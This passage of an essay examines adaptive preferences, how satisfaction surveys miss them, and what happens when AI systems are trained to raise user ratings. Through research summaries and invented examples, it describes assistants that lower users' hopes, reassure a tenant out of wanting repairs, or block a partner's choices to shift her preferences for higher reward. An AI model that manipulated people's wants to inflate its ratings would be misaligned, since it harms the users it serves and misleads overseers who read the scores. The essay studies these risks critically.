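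In *The Consequences of Perceived Discrimination for Psychological Well-Being* (2014), Schmitt and colleagues reviewed hundreds of results and found a correlation of about −0.23 between perceiving discrimination and wellbeing. In the experiments they reviewed, leading people to believe that discrimination against their group was widespread lowered their wellbeing a little, so part of the link is probably causal. A government could therefore raise wellbeing scores either by stopping the discrimination or by keeping people from hearing about it.

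### Three women who answer 7

All this evidence consists of people's answers, and the same answer can have different causes. Imagine three women who each rate their satisfaction 7 out of 10 in a first interview. Each then loses a good job and is still without one five years later. Suppose we could also measure how they really feel on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Before the loss | Soon after | Five years later |
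|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's feelings | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Ana's answer | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Beth's feelings | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Beth's answer | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Clara's feelings | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Clara's answer | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Ana never minded losing her job. Beth was miserable after losing hers but recovered. Clara is still as miserable as she was at first, but she now rates her life a 7 because she compares herself with other unemployed people. This is a scale shift, a change in what a person means by a number without a matching change in feeling. Yearly interviews can distinguish Ana from the other two, but they can't distinguish Beth from Clara, who have given the same answers every year.

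Oswald and Powdthavee imagined a disabled person thinking, "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". They doubted that adjusting the scale in this way explained their results, because people who had been disabled for years still gave lower scores than they had before becoming disabled. That rules out a complete adjustment, but a partial one would produce the partial recovery in scores that they found.

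A scale shift can also hide a change for the worse. The people in the German study gave much the same answers after four years of poverty as in the first year. If they had begun to judge their lives by lower standards in that time, the same answers would mean that they felt worse. Clark and colleagues suggest that worries about scale shifts don't arise if scores never recover, but this is true only of the worry that a recovery might be false.

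It isn't always clear what should count as a false recovery. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, point out that somebody can stop feeling an unpleasant sensation, feel it without noticing, notice it without judging it to be bad, or judge it to be bad without saying so. People may also avoid what troubles them, or have friends who keep it away from them. Some people give a high score because they think it would be ungrateful not to. Researchers may record all of these as adaptation.

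Clara's case is harder to classify if her new standard is sincere. A hedonist would say that she has not recovered, since she feels as bad as she did at first. But life satisfaction is a judgement, and she may really judge her life more favourably than she used to. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in that judgement could say she is better off. Whether her 7 is misleading depends on what the survey was supposed to measure.

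### Telling recovery from a change of scale

Researchers sometimes try to avoid the problem by asking a different kind of question. Oswald and Powdthavee repeated their analysis with a measure of psychiatric distress, which includes questions about problems such as lost sleep, and found a recovery there too. Dickson and colleagues used the same questionnaire. Lost sleep is probably harder to reinterpret than a score out of 7. But people answer many of these questions by saying whether they have a problem more than usual. Somebody who has slept badly for three years may truthfully answer "no more than usual", so the questionnaire can show a recovery where there has been none.

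Another approach is to ask people about their mood at many moments during the day. Riis and colleagues, whom Oswald and Powdthavee cite, did this with kidney dialysis patients in 2005 and found little evidence that they were less happy than healthy people. A patient reporting her current mood doesn't have to compare her whole life with anything, so there is less room for her standards to affect the answer, although she still has to decide what counts as a good mood.

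Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Suppose Beth and Clara each read about a woman whose feelings are at 40. Beth rates the woman 4, and Clara rates her 7. Clara also rates herself 7, so a researcher can infer that Clara feels no better than 40.

Gary King and colleagues used the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), which compared how much say people in China and Mexico thought they had in what their governments did. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for decades. But over 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an imaginary person who had no clean water and suffered in silence. After King and colleagues corrected for this,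 the Mexicans' ratings were higher.

In this example, deprived people's answers make them look better off than they are. The method assumes that people judge themselves and the person in the vignette by the same standard, and that they all understand the description in the same way. It works fairly well for political influence, but it has a particular weakness with adaptive preferences. A woman who has sincerely stopped valuing education will give a high rating both to herself and to an imaginary woman who never went to school. A researcher might conclude that she uses high numbers generously, when in fact she has changed her mind about what makes a life good. The correction would then remove the adaptation the researcher was looking for.

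Researchers can also ask people to rate their past. Beth would say she was at 7 before she lost her job and is at 7 now. Clara now uses a 7 for feelings she used to call a 4, so she would have to rate her earlier life near the top of the scale, and her answers would show the loss. Medical researchers have long used such questions to check whether patients' standards have changed during treatment.

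This works only if people remember how they felt. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik compared people's memories of their past satisfaction with the scores they had given at the time. Happy people tended to exaggerate how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people how much their lives had got worse. So Clara might report a loss partly because she is unhappy today.

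Prati and Senik nevertheless think that recalled ratings are useful. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), they used them to argue that Americans became substantially happier between the 1950s and the early 2000s but kept raising their standards, so average scores barely changed. They also suggest that changing standards could explain why Ukrainians have reported about the same life satisfaction during the war as before it. If they are right, a stable average can hide a large gain or a large loss in happiness. But their correction depends on memories that their own earlier work found to be biased.

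A newer method doesn't rely on memory. It uses questions to which everybody ought to give the same answer. Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 people such questions online and found that they used the scales in very different ways. Correcting for this changed some standard findings about wellbeing but not others. The method is promising for comparing people, but to detect a change in how Clara uses the scale, researchers would have to ask her the same questions before and after she lost her job. Even then, the questions might miss a change in her standard for judging lives, because she could still rate everything else as she did before.

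There is also some evidence that people's scores roughly reflect how they feel. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, found that people who gave low scores to their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods were more likely to leave them later, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. This wouldn't happen if people chose the numbers at random. But the test works best for people who can leave. Vasanti stayed in her marriage for years, and an observer who relied on her actions would have thought she was satisfied with it.

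### What people seem to get used to

People apparently get used to higher incomes quite thoroughly. Many people's reported satisfaction also recovers a good deal after they become disabled, especially when the disability is moderate, though the size of the recovery depends on the method used to estimate it, and some of it may reflect a change in how people use the answer scale. Satisfaction recovers much less after people fall into poverty. Clark and colleagues add that studies have generally found that people adapt to most life events, but not to unemployment.

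One possible reason poverty is different is that it keeps causing new trouble. A man who has lost a leg can learn to manage stairs, which stay the same from day to day, but a woman who can't pay her rent this month will owe rent again next month. If this is right, people may adapt better to a deprivation that stays the same and lets them plan than to one that regularly surprises them. That would also fit the underpaid worker who can count on her 60, but none of these studies tested the idea directly.

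The evidence is thinnest for people who have gone without something all their lives. Panel researchers need an answer from before the deprivation began, and a girl who grew up where no girl went to school can't give one. In the pavement interviews in Calcutta, people were more satisfied than one might expect but still unhappy about their housing and health. Widows in the 1944 survey near Calcutta rarely complained of ill health, possibly because they had grown used to it, but the survey doesn't establish this. So Sen may be right about lifelong deprivation even though most of the panel evidence on poverty goes against him.

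His case against relying on satisfaction scores requires only that some deprived people, not most, are content and that their scores don't reveal what they lack. But the evidence does affect which people we should worry about. A worker whose employer cuts her wage from 100 to 60 will probably still be dissatisfied several years later, and a survey has a fair chance of picking this up. A worker who has earned 60 since her first day may well rate her satisfaction at 7, and nobody has a record of what she would have said if she had earned 100.

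## What happens when a system is trained to raise satisfaction

A statistician who takes an adapted worker's satisfaction score of 7 at face value misjudges her situation but doesn't change what she wants. A computer program that talks to her every day might change that. If its developers keep adjusting it to raise her score, and lower hopes produce higher scores, the program may end up lowering her hopes, much as the posters did in the wage example.

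Early warnings about adaptive preferences in AI were about the statistician's kind of mistake. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked whose wishes or which values should guide AI systems. He objected to using revealed preferences, the ones people show by their behaviour, because people sometimes choose what harms them and some of their preferences are about how other people should live. He also quoted Sen on how people with little hope reconcile themselves to deprivation, and warned that AI could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

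Suppose a job-matching program learns from the advertisements people click on. Women whom employers have always turned away from well-paid work may have stopped clicking on advertisements for it, so the program stops showing them any. It has learned their preferences correctly, but it passes the employers' discrimination on to the next round of hiring. Gabriel's warning applies to this case, where the women had given up before the program was introduced, but it doesn't cover a program that makes them give up.

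### A model in which wants can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of that possibility. Engineers often train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward, a number that stands for success. The usual model assumes that one fixed reward function says how good each step is. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. Their model has five parts:

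- *s*, the state of the outside world
- *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs or moods that affect her evaluations
- *a*, the action the AI takes
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each new *s* and *θ*, given the old ones and the action
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>, a reward function for each cognitive state, which says how she would rate any step while in that state

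A hypothetical tenant with a damp flat uses her housing association's AI assistant. Each week the assistant can press for a repair, do nothing, or reassure her that damp is normal. She rates the week out of 10, and her rating depends on whether she still wants the damp gone.

| Her state of mind | Press for repair | Do nothing | Reassure her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the damp gone | 5 | 4 | 1 |
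| Has resigned herself to it | 7 | 9 | 10 |

At first she wants the damp gone, so reassurance annoys her. But it also works, and by the following week she has resigned herself and stays that way. The other two actions leave her state of mind as it was. (Once resigned, she likes pressing least, because she no longer minds the damp and does mind the workmen.)

Over two weeks, pressing for the repair scores 5 + 5 = 10, and reassuring her scores 1 + 10 = 11. No other combination scores more than 10, so a program trained to maximise the two-week total would learn to reassure her. Suppose pressing would have got the wall fixed by the end of the second week, leaving her with a dry flat, and she would then have rated every later week 10. Pressing would still stay one point behind for as long as she lived there.

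The assistant in this example adds up her ratings as she gives them, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. They proved a result about this kind of reward for a person who has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can earn a higher average reward in the long run by changing the person than it could without changing them, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes them. In this example, annoying her lowers the total once, but the higher ratings she gives afterward add to it every week.

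In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one earns −100 and each later one earns 100, while each step the AI leaves him alone earns 10. Converting him therefore earns less than leaving him alone over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30).

Another case in the paper is closer to the fable. In an imagined version of the cooking game Overcooked, a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, and at first the person enjoys delivering plates but not onions. Doing a job makes her like it more, and each onion she delivers moves her halfway towards caring only about onions. The robot's task is to maximise her reward, and she would have three deliveries to enjoy in every soup if she liked onions, instead of one. The robot can therefore raise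 her reward by blocking the plates until she gives in and carries onions. After she delivers three, onions have 87.5% of the weight in her preferences. She has adapted to a smaller feasible set, which the robot made smaller in order to raise her reward.

Carroll and colleagues argue that defending real-time reward on the grounds that reassurance leaves the tenant much more satisfied assumes that one can add up wellbeing over time and compare the ratings of a person's earlier and later selves. The second assumption is especially doubtful here. If resignation has also changed what she means by a 10, the assistant may have raised her rating without improving her wellbeing. Letting her earlier self give reassurance a much lower rating to prevent it would not help, because her later self could raise its own rating in response, and so on without end.

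### Eight ways of choosing whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI that can change people. The table applies each objective to the tenant, and the last column gives the main drawback the researchers found.

| Objective | What counts | Best policy for the tenant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her rating at each moment | Reassure | Often favours changing her |
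| Final reward | Her last outlook, applied to the whole period | Reassure | Ignores what she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Her first outlook, applied to the whole period | Press | Can lock that outlook in |
| Natural shifts | The outlooks she would have had without the AI | Press | Gives up on improving on those outlooks |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her rating at each moment, if her outlook develops as it would have without the AI | Press | May leave the AI little to do |
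| Myopic reward | Her current rating of the next step only | Press | Still allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One outlook that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook she could have must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Do nothing | Often permits nothing else |

Final reward favours influence even more strongly than real-time reward does. If only the tenant's last outlook counts, her annoyance in the first week drops out of the total, and reassurance scores higher even over a single week, by 10 to 5. Carroll and colleagues think that the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. They compare real-time reward to the way recommendation systems learn from clicks.

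Initial reward gets the tenant her repair, but it would fail a tenant who had grown up in damp flats and was resigned from the start. The highest-scoring policy would be to reassure her and, if she began to want something better, to talk her out of it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Initial reward also doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave people's outlook alone. In a case they adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that served his first outlook would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would hate the life once he had it.

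The natural-shifts objective depends on what would have happened without the AI. If the tenant would have given up by the second week anyway, the policy that scores best is to press for the repair in the first week and reassure her in the second. The objective therefore prevents the AI from causing her resignation but lets it take advantage of resignation that somebody else caused.

A myopic program optimizes only one step ahead, so it can't trade the tenant's annoyance now for high ratings later. But some ways of influencing people get results immediately. Misleading headlines, for example, attract clicks today but put readers off the site tomorrow, and only a program that optimizes over a longer period would learn to avoid them. Shortening that period therefore removes some incentives to influence people and adds others.

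ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability: under every outlook the person could come to have, she must rate the policy at least as highly as being left alone. If several policies pass, the AI must choose one that no other passing policy improves on under some outlook without being worse under another. In the tenant's case only inaction passes. She now rates two weeks of reassurance at 2 and two weeks of inaction at 8, which rules out reassurance. If she became resigned, she would rate two weeks of pressing at 14 and two weeks of inaction at 18, which rules out pressing too. This seems the wrong result, because she is owed the repair and would only become resigned if the assistant talked her into it, which nobody should do.

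Choosing a different one of the eight would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired woman off the couch. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has more energy she is glad of it and wants more. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish them. Nussbaum made a similar point about people who stop wanting to fly and people who stop wanting political equality. Telling such cases apart requires some knowledge of flying and equality, or of exercise and conspiracy theories.

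These examples prove that each objective can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. The numbers are invented, and Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI starts with an accurate model of how people's wants change, which real systems would have to learn.

### Advice that people like until they act on it

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations between people and the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

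A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that her colleagues are spying on her, rule on whether her partner is a bad person, or write every message she sends him. This potential doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Doctors have it too, since patients depend on them for treatment and information, and whether it causes harm depends on how they use it.

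Another version of Claude rated the conversations on a four-level scale. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential was rare, occurring in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

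To find out whether users minded, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average, though, when users seemed to have adopted the assistant's value judgments or acted on its advice. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back to say that "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a larger share of thumbs up than average.

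The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers identified these cases partly by whether the user expressed regret. They would often not have counted someone who sent a drafted message and was happy with how it went. The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem. People who never find out that a conversation misled them can't mark it down for that, like the worker who is cheerful because she doesn't know that the men beside her earn more.

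Developers often use ratings like these to train a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward for training an assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and selected the one the model scored highest. This did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may have offset some of the users' liking for disempowering ones. The test therefore shows neither that a system learns to disempower people nor that training corrects the problem.

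Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of what matters in a case of injustice. They say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that standard, an underpaid worker who knows what her employer owes her and has sincerely decided not to care isn't disempowered. The study is about something close to autonomy in Elster's sense, whereas Sen would still ask what the worker is able to do.

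### Wanting more of what pleases less

One drawback of the Claude study is that it didn't randomly assign people to different kinds of conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the five for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

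In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. People rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

People came to like the warm versions less but kept wanting to talk to them. They were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and the sadness grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health. Talking to the warm versions lifted people's mood a little more than talking to the cold ones, but this effect also faded.

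Sadness grew mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the increase may partly reflect an ordinary dislike of endings. Not everyone had this experience. About 45% of participants came to like and want the AI more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the AI more but like it less.

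The participants had something every weekday and came to want it more as they enjoyed it less, a little like Parfit's addict, who craves a drug he doesn't enjoy. This is nearly the reverse of what happens to the fox, who stops wanting what he can't have. So a system that changes people's wants may leave them wanting more of the system, rather than content with less.

The trial also shows how a developer could choose such a system by accident. A developer who compared the versions after one session would pick a warm one and overestimate how engaging people would find it a month later. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train AI on preferences from single interactions. In the trial, however, the researchers set the degree of warmth themselves and the models didn't learn from the participants, so it shows how a warm system affects people but doesn't show what training would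 produce.

Neither study was about people with a grievance against whoever ran the system. Many of the worrying Claude conversations were about partners, relatives and health, and the people in the trial discussed either their personal lives or British politics. Nobody asked them whether the AI had changed what they expected from an employer, a landlord or the government. To find that out, researchers could assign some tenants with outstanding complaints to an assistant trained on their ratings and others to one trained on completed repairs, then ask both groups some months later what they thought their landlord owed them.

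### Contentment that nobody aimed at

The housing association might succeed even if Veyne was right that rulers can't make their subjects content by trying to, because a system that learns from feedback can make people content without any intention to do so.

Suppose the association's program tests thousands of ways of answering complaints and keeps those that lead to higher ratings. One reply mentions that most flats in the area have some damp. Tenants who get it give slightly higher ratings the next month, so the program sends it more often. No manager wanted tenants to become resigned, and nothing in the program refers to resignation. The tenants' contentment is still a byproduct, as Veyne said it had to be, but now a process reliably produces more of it.

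Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence fits this case. An objective creates an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy for it makes their wants develop differently from how they would have without the AI. The definition deliberately includes accidental influence. They give the example of a program whose only goal is to behave as randomly as possible. That goal has nothing to do with people's wants, but the program's behaviour could still change them.

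The housing association's reply about damp is still in use because it raised the ratings, so the benefit to the association is part of the reason its tenants are content. Elster denied that the benefit to rulers explains their subjects' contentment. He may be right about the ancient world, but his claim doesn't hold for the housing association. An association could get the same result without a computer, though more slowly, by promoting the managers with the highest scores and telling everyone else to copy their letters.

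Veyne could answer that tenants will notice. If they learn that the association keeps whatever wording calms them down, they may stop believing what it tells them, as adults often do with propaganda. In Colburn's terms the influence is covert, since it would probably lose much of its force if tenants knew why they were reading that particular sentence. But the Claude study suggests that people don't always resist much. Users asked for verdicts and scripts and seldom argued with the answers, and Anthropic concluded that they were giving up their judgment voluntarily. They had chosen to ask an assistant they presumably trusted, though, and tenants may be warier of one their landlord runs.

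A more serious obstacle is that the program can only make use of adaptation that happens. The people in the German panel who fell into poverty were about as dissatisfied after four years as in the first year. If tenants don't adapt to damp either, no reply will make them content with it, so the program will have no such reply to learn.

But scores can also rise without tenants becoming content, if they start using the scale differently. A message that mentions families in much worse housing, sent just before the survey, might lead a miserable tenant to answer 7 instead of 4. The program would keep using that message too, because it is trained to raise scores. The association would see its scores go up but couldn't tell from them whether its tenants had given up on the repair, felt as bad as ever, or finally had dry walls.

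## Amended objectives and the cases each still gets wrong

The housing association could change what its program maximises. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed ways to repair objectives like this one, and the underpaid worker is a good test of them. She rates her life at 4 when she is frustrated on 60 a week, at 7 when she is resigned to that wage, and at 9 on the 100 her employer owes her. Lowering her hopes with a poster campaign costs 5 and paying her in full costs 40, so a manager who wants the most satisfaction for the money will run the campaign. A better objective would lead the manager to pay the worker in full.

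### Counting only informed wants

The economist John Harsanyi thought society should satisfy people's "true" preferences, not simply the ones they show. As Nussbaum quotes him, someone's true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy had a similar purpose.

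Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, defended the general idea of removing some preferences before adding up the rest. He thought we should try this before turning to rights, which critics of utilitarianism often say people need as protection from one another's cruel or perverse preferences. A person's reasons for a want, or their other wants, may be grounds for ignoring it. Rights, by contrast, block certain results at the end of a decision. Laundering is still a form of welfarism, because only what people want or would want counts.

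Laundering works well for the worker who doesn't know that the men beside her earn 100. If she would want the same pay once she knew, her true preference is for 100.

Correcting preferences for missing information doesn't help a woman who already knows what the men at her work earn and has given up on equal pay. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that preferences adapted to an oppressive environment are no more informed or rational than the ones they replaced. More facts therefore can't settle which to count. Harsanyi could say that she isn't in the right state of mind. But Nussbaum thinks he would then have to include freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth in his definition of that state, which would take him a long way from welfarism.

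She illustrates this with videos made by SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India. Poor women who watch other poor women working as health workers gain the confidence to try it themselves, and most people would call that progress. Different videos might have taught them to stay hidden in the house. Those would also have changed their minds, but hardly anyone would say they had revealed the women's true preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same complaint about laundered preferences in general. Someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and preferences alone can't settle that.

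Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, including envy and resentment. That could make things worse for a worker who hasn't adapted. If she wants 100 because the men get it, and is angry with her employer for refusing, an official might classify her want as envy and her anger as resentment, and exclude both. To tell whether she is merely envious, the official would have to know whether her pay is unjust.

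### Giving resigned satisfaction less weight

Elster thought that satisfying a want counts for less if the want came from resignation. He proposed no formula, but a simple one would be

value = autonomy weight × satisfaction,

where the weight is 1 for wants that are fully the person's own and lower for others. If resigned satisfaction gets a weight of 0.5, the resigned worker's 7 is worth only 3.5, less than the 4 she had when she was frustrated. The campaign now does harm, and the manager has to raise her pay to improve the total.

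The result depends heavily on the weight. At a weight of 0.8, resignation is worth 5.6, so the campaign gains 1.6 points for a cost of 5, or 0.32 points per unit of cost, compared with 0.125 for full pay. The campaign gains more per unit of cost than full pay at any weight above about 0.66, and nobody knows how to measure autonomy that precisely. Edelman and colleagues note that a person who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

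Even a perfect measure of autonomy would give the wrong result for some workers. A Stoic worker who deliberately trains herself to be content with 60 a week has a weight of 1, so her satisfaction score of 7 counts in full. An employer could therefore meet his target by openly offering evening classes in Stoic philosophy at 5 a head. The workers' contentment might be autonomous, but he would still owe each of them another 40 a week.

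Discounting can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a heater in the workshop would raise a resigned worker's score from 7 to 8 and a frustrated worker's from 4 to 5. If the weight of 0.5 applies to everything the resigned worker feels, her extra comfort counts half as much as the frustrated worker's, so the frustrated worker gets the heater first. One could try to discount only her satisfaction with her wage, but she gives a single score for her whole life.

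### Asking the earlier self

Another amendment keeps people's own judgments but changes when they make them. One version scores every policy by the wants people had before anyone tried to change those wants. A stricter version requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by both people's earlier wants and their later ones. This is close to the most cautious of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared. Both versions reflect a subjectivist view that people have authority over how their own wants develop.

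Both versions give the right result for the worker who originally hoped for 100. A resigned life on 60 is poor by her earlier wants, so the campaign fails. Full pay also passes the stricter test, because the money would leave her no worse off even after she had stopped hoping for it. That test serves her better than the tenant with the damp flat, who came to mind the workmen more than the damp.

But a worker who has expected 60 since her first day has no earlier wants that her wage fails to meet. If she would rate her life at 9 whether she earned 60 or 100, the stricter test allows her employer to pay her 100 but gives him no reason to.

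The stricter test also blocks some good changes. A woman who grew up believing that wives shouldn't handle money might dread a bookkeeping course, take it anyway, and be very glad she did. Her earlier self would have vetoed it. According to Nussbaum, Mill gave special importance to what people prefer once they have tried both liberty and its absence. That standard would allow the course, but nobody can consult the woman's experience of it before she has tried it.

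Dropping the veto and asking only the later self brings back the original problem. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a framework for AI systems that affect what people want, includes a condition of this kind among several others. The condition limits how dissatisfied a person may be with the course of events, judged by her final preferences. A successful campaign would easily meet it, because a fully resigned worker has no regrets.

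Averaging her judgments over time doesn't solve the problem either. If the worker is frustrated for one year and resigned for the next nineteen, and each year counts equally, her resignation will outweigh her frustration by nineteen to one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt there is an easy way to choose the weights, and add that this approach leaves out what makes her one person rather than a series of people.

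### Waiting longer before asking

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one mode of their language models optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in to this mode, which is meant for advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions, not for tasks like writing code. Developers would measure later outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals, instead of approval at the end of a reply. They could follow up with willing users days or weeks later, and could include standard life-satisfaction questionnaires.

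One example from Anderson and colleagues is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is pleasant to hear and may be true, but hearing it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. The underlying view is that wellbeing consists in how a life goes over time, though they don't commit to a particular theory of it.

The worker's case shows both the promise of this and how long "long-term" may have to be. Imagine that she asks an assistant whether to go on pressing for her 40. If it reassures her, she settles at 7 immediately. If it helps her press, she spends a year at 4, wins, and then stays at 9. The two courses give the same total after two and a half years:

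7 × 2.5 = 4 × 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 17.5.

A follow-up after a few weeks would favour reassurance, while one that covered three years would favour pressing. If she could also lose and stay frustrated, then even over a very long period, pressing gives the higher expected score only if her chance of winning is above 60%.

However long the period, this objective still gives the wrong answer for a worker who adapts so completely that she rates her life at 9 on 60. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to good things as a reason to distrust short-term boosts. But people can get used to losses too, and waiting allows more time for that and for a scale shift, which would make a loss look smaller than it is.

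Measuring progress towards goals has a similar weakness. If the worker's stated goal is to stop worrying about money, resignation counts as progress. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want people to choose for themselves what kind of flourishing an AI should support, and distinguish guidance that users have consented to from goals that experts impose on them. This sensibly protects against paternalism, but the obedient wife in Friedman's example, who wants to be rid of her disobedient wants, could consent to an assistant that helped her do that.

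Anderson and colleagues also propose comparing which groups of users a model agrees with and which it challenges, which can be done without waiting. If the model soothed women who mentioned low pay but taught men to negotiate, the comparison could reveal the difference even if every woman was delighted with the advice. It would not reveal a problem if the model soothed everyone equally.

### Limiting how far a system may change people

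Kanwal and Tran would also limit the influence itself. Their rule compares a person's expected preferences under an AI system with her expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the two at time t. A system may operate only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t,

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap. (Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula caps the distance itself.) The rule fits Elster's view that deliberately shaping other people's wants is wrong whether or not it makes them happier.

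To apply this to the worker, represent her preferences by the wage she hopes for, and suppose that without the campaign she would keep hoping for 100. The posters lower her hopes by 10 a week for four weeks, so the distances are 10, 20, 30 and 40, which add up to 100. Either a budget of 60 or a cap of 25 would rule this out. A slower campaign would also run into the budget, because a lasting change uses up more of it every week. Even a lasting drop of 5 would exhaust it in twelve weeks. If the manager still wanted a higher score, the manager would have to consider paying more.

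The rule limits good influence as strictly as bad. Suppose a worker has always expected 60, and an assistant tells her truthfully that the job should pay 100. If she believes it, her hopes rise by 40 at once, which breaks the cap. Kanwal and Tran's separate condition says that a system must not increase factual errors that shape people's preferences, and may help to reduce them. But a system has to satisfy all their conditions together, so telling her the truth could meet this condition and still break the cap.

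They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences encode structural harm such as discrimination, and say that a system may then have to intervene to protect people's agency. They also allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for an educational program. For the worker, the baseline could be an honest union representative, who would have told her about the 100 in the first week. Compared with that baseline, an assistant that told her would have no extra influence, while one that kept quiet would be holding her hopes down. The result therefore depends on the baseline, and choosing one requires a view about what somebody should have told her.

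The legal theorist Cass Sunstein gives a further reason not to treat the existing situation as neutral. According to Nussbaum, he argues that laws and existing holdings help form people's preferences. For example, people value an object more when they own it than when they could buy it. If the worker expects 60 because of years of unequal pay, a limit on moving her away from 60 protects the effect of that inequality.

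### Measuring what people are able to do

The amendments so far all rely on people's attitudes. A government could instead measure capabilities, as Sen and Nussbaum recommend, and treat satisfaction as additional evidence or ignore it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) develops this approach for an economy in which AI can do much of the valuable cognitive work. Wages, prices and people's choices might then be poor guides to what benefits people, especially if AI systems help create the wants they satisfy.

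Ruan defines value as the difference something makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, taking into account who gains and staying within social and planetary limits. Assessors would first profile each affected group's health, finances, relationships and agency, among other things, and compare the profile with what would otherwise have happened. They could summarise the profile in a single score for a particular decision, but a high score couldn't make up for pushing anyone below certain floors, including basic health and material security, and freedom from manipulation.

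Ruan imagines two firms that use identical AI to halve the human hours needed for each unit of output. One dismisses people quickly, monitors those who remain, and passes most of the gains to its shareholders. The other introduces the change gradually, shares its profits and shortens the working week. Ordinary measures of productivity and profit rank the firms about equally, while the profiles favour the second. The profiles would still record the first firm's former employees as less secure even if they had come to terms with losing their jobs.

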